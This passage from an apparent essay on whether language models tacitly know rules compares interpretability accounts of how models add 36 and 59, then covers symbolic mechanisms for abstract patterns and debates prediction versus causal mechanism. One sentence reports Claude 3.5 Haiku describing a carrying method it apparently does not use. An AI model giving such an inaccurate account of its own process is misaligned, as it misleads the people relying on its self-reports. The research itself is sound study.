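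Setting a phenomenon's own units to zero lowered accuracy on it by 7.61 percentage points on average, against 1.68 for random units. The drop ranged from 0.76 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.91 in a Gemma model. More importantly, Kryvosheieva and colleagues ablated the units for one phenomenon at a time. Their only evidence that phenomena share units is that the sets overlap, and they acknowledge that further interventions are needed to test the shared units. They also recorded the units at the end of each sentence, after any error had happened, so some of the shared units may register agreement errors without helping the model produce correct agreement.

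### One sum, three accounts

Arithmetic has rules that nobody disputes, which makes it easier to say what a model would have to do to follow them. At school, we learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing the 5 and carrying the 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Three groups of researchers have studied how language models do such sums, and none describes the models using this method.

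Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than one general algorithm or memorised sums. Each heuristic is a unit that responds to a simple pattern in the problem and pushes the model towards answers that fit it. For example, one unit in layer 30 responds when the result lies between 4 and 6, and the answers it promotes most include "5", "05" and "005". For 36 + 59, we can imagine one unit for totals in the nineties, another for odd totals and a third for multiples of five. Several answers would fit one or two of these patterns, but only 95 fits all three.

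Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe something much closer to the Clock algorithm for modular addition. They propose that models place numbers on a helix, a spiral that combines a steadily growing component with several circles:

state for a ≈ C × (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

C is a matrix fitted to the model's activations, and T is the number of steps in one full turn of a circle. On the circle with T = 10, each step is 36°, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is 180° after subtracting a full turn, the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle with T = 100, 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°. These add up to 342°, the position of both 95 and 195, and the steady component distinguishes the two.

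They fitted the helix to 80 per cent of the numbers and used the formula to construct states for the remaining 20 per cent. When they patched these states into the model, the helix still did better than a standard statistical summary of the activations. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. Removing the helix from a layer harmed addition about as much as removing the whole layer. The result for the held-out numbers is strong evidence for a systematic variable, because a list with an arbitrary code for each number could not have predicted their states.

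Lindsey and colleagues, who traced opposites in three languages, also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel routes. One roughly estimates the total, while the other has a component for numbers ending in 6 and 9, which fixes the last digit as 5. If the estimate puts the total between 88 and 97, only 95 ends in the right digit. But when someone asks the model how it got the answer, it describes carrying the 1, a school rule that it can state but apparently doesn't use.

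There are 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the three accounts differ in how many of them depend on the part that determines the last digit.

| Account | Part that fixes the 5 in 95 | Sums that use this part |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristics | Units for totals ending in 5 (illustrative) | 1,000 |
| Helix | Circles with T = 2, 5 and 10 | 10,000 |
| Tracing | Component for 6 + 9, in that order | 100 |

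The three papers are about different models, so all three could be right. They could even be right about the same model, because a unit that reads the circle with T = 2 is also a unit for odd totals, much as a unit in the card-shuffling networks could be described with matrices or with places. The helix experiments mainly concern how the model represents a number before it adds. If an experimenter replaces the state for 36 with the state for 37, the total should go up by one whether a single mechanism adds the angles or a hundred separate components read them. The list network for 125 strings passed the same kind of test. The helix is therefore well supported as a variable, but the evidence that a single rule operates on it is weaker.

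### Do heuristics add up to knowledge of addition?

A model with many partial heuristics may still know addition. The school method also relies on a table of a hundred digit sums, which children learn by heart, and Evans's native speaker has a separate state for each name. The mirror constraint allows a theory to have more than one rule, and calling those rules heuristics makes no difference.

Which theory a model tacitly knows depends on which theory its parts match. Suppose a model has an exact entry for each pair of last digits and a reliable way of placing the total within a range of ten. Together these give the right answer to every sum. If each entry is used in all and only the hundred sums with its pair of last digits, and could fail without the others failing, the model tacitly knows a theory of addition with these parts. That theory is correct for numbers up to 99, though it has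 no rule for carrying. Such a model would know addition about as well as someone who learned a different method at school.

This verdict does not apply to every bag of heuristics. The ten answers that the layer-30 unit promotes most also include "948" and "891", which have nothing to do with totals between 4 and 6. No rule about numbers describes what this unit does. We could write a rule for any unit in any network by listing its exact effects, and the unit would match the rule perfectly. If such rules counted as theories, every network would tacitly know a theory of itself, and the criterion would exclude nothing. The theory therefore has to be about what the inputs and outputs represent, which here means numbers.

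A model can tacitly know heuristics that are exactly true of numbers, and if these together determine every sum, it also tacitly knows a theory of addition. If its units only make some answers more likely and offset one another's errors, it may conform to addition without tacitly knowing either the heuristics or the theory. To test which is true of a given model, an experimenter could disable the component that adds the last digits 6 and 9, then check all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, including the 100 that need the component and the 9,900 that don't. She could then test three-digit numbers, where an entry for last digits could still work unchanged but a unit for totals in the nineties would not help.

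### Patterns of arbitrary words

The models in these studies had seen a great deal of English and many sums in training, but abstract patterns can test whether a model can apply a rule to items it has never seen together. Given "la mo la", "ti bu ti" and "ke do", most people would continue with "ke", because the third syllable repeats the first. With 1,000 syllables, there are 999,000 ways to fill the pattern using two different syllables, so a model could hardly rely on a list of cases.

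Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, identified three stages in Llama3-70B, each carried out by attention heads. In the early layers, heads replace each item with an abstract role based on which items are the same, so that "la mo la" becomes A B A. In the middle layers, other heads predict which role comes next, such as A after "ke do". In the late layers, a third set of heads finds the item with that role, in this case "ke".

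The roles are variables, and the middle stage is a good candidate for a rule that operates on them. If the same heads predict the next role whatever the syllables are, they are a causal common factor for the whole pattern. But "the third repeats the first" is a slightly odd rule to attribute to the model, because it exists only while the model is processing this prompt. If the examples had been "la mo mo" and "ti bu bu", the same heads should have led to "do". The model's weights store a method for continuing patterns. The model tacitly knows this method in a lasting sense, as Anna knows her rules even when she is asleep, but it picks up the particular pattern from each prompt. Disabling the middle heads should therefore spoil both patterns, whereas changing the roles they receive could turn one pattern into the other.

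Such mechanisms do not always develop straight away. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports on networks trained from scratch on a similar task. Those trained with a small vocabulary and few rules first relied on simple statistics of the items, and developed the symbolic stages only with further training. The network that learned to add angles likewise memorised sums first. Two models with the same design can therefore differ in whether they have the rule, depending on their training data and how long they were trained.

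### Prediction without causes

Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, doubt that causes should matter so much. They argue that a scientific model can be good without representing the mechanisms of what it models. Kepler's model of the solar system describes the planets' elliptical orbits but not the forces behind them. It still implies that Venus must show phases like the Moon's, because Venus orbits closer to the Sun than Earth does. The model captures what they call modal structure, which includes facts about what would or must happen as well as what does. Similarly, people built precise thermometers before they had a good theory of what thermometers measured.

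On this view, a language model captures some of the modal structure of English if it predicts what people would say in cases outside its training data, but the model gives only indirect access to any rules in a speaker's mind. This seems right, and it supports the distinction between conforming to rules and tacitly knowing them, since the rule network and the list network predict the 125 pronunciations equally well.

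Ladyman and Nefdt ask how the network relates to human language, whereas the criterion concerns only the network. An experimenter can show that three attention heads serve seven constructions in Pythia 1B without showing anything about people. Ladyman and Nefdt accept that successful manipulation is a sign that a model represents causal structure, but they mean manipulation of the system being modelled, not of the model itself. Turning a gear in a mechanical planetarium, for example, shows how the planetarium works but does not move the planets.

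Experiments on language models can still suggest what to look for in speakers. Using a large collection of ordinary text, Boguraev and Mahowald found that their models represent "and" differently in "looked down and saw", where the two actions are related, and in "hates art and loves", where it merely joins two phrases. The two uses are spelled and pronounced the same, and standard grammars treat them as one word. Boguraev and Mahowald propose that people also distinguish them, a hypothesis that remains to be tested.
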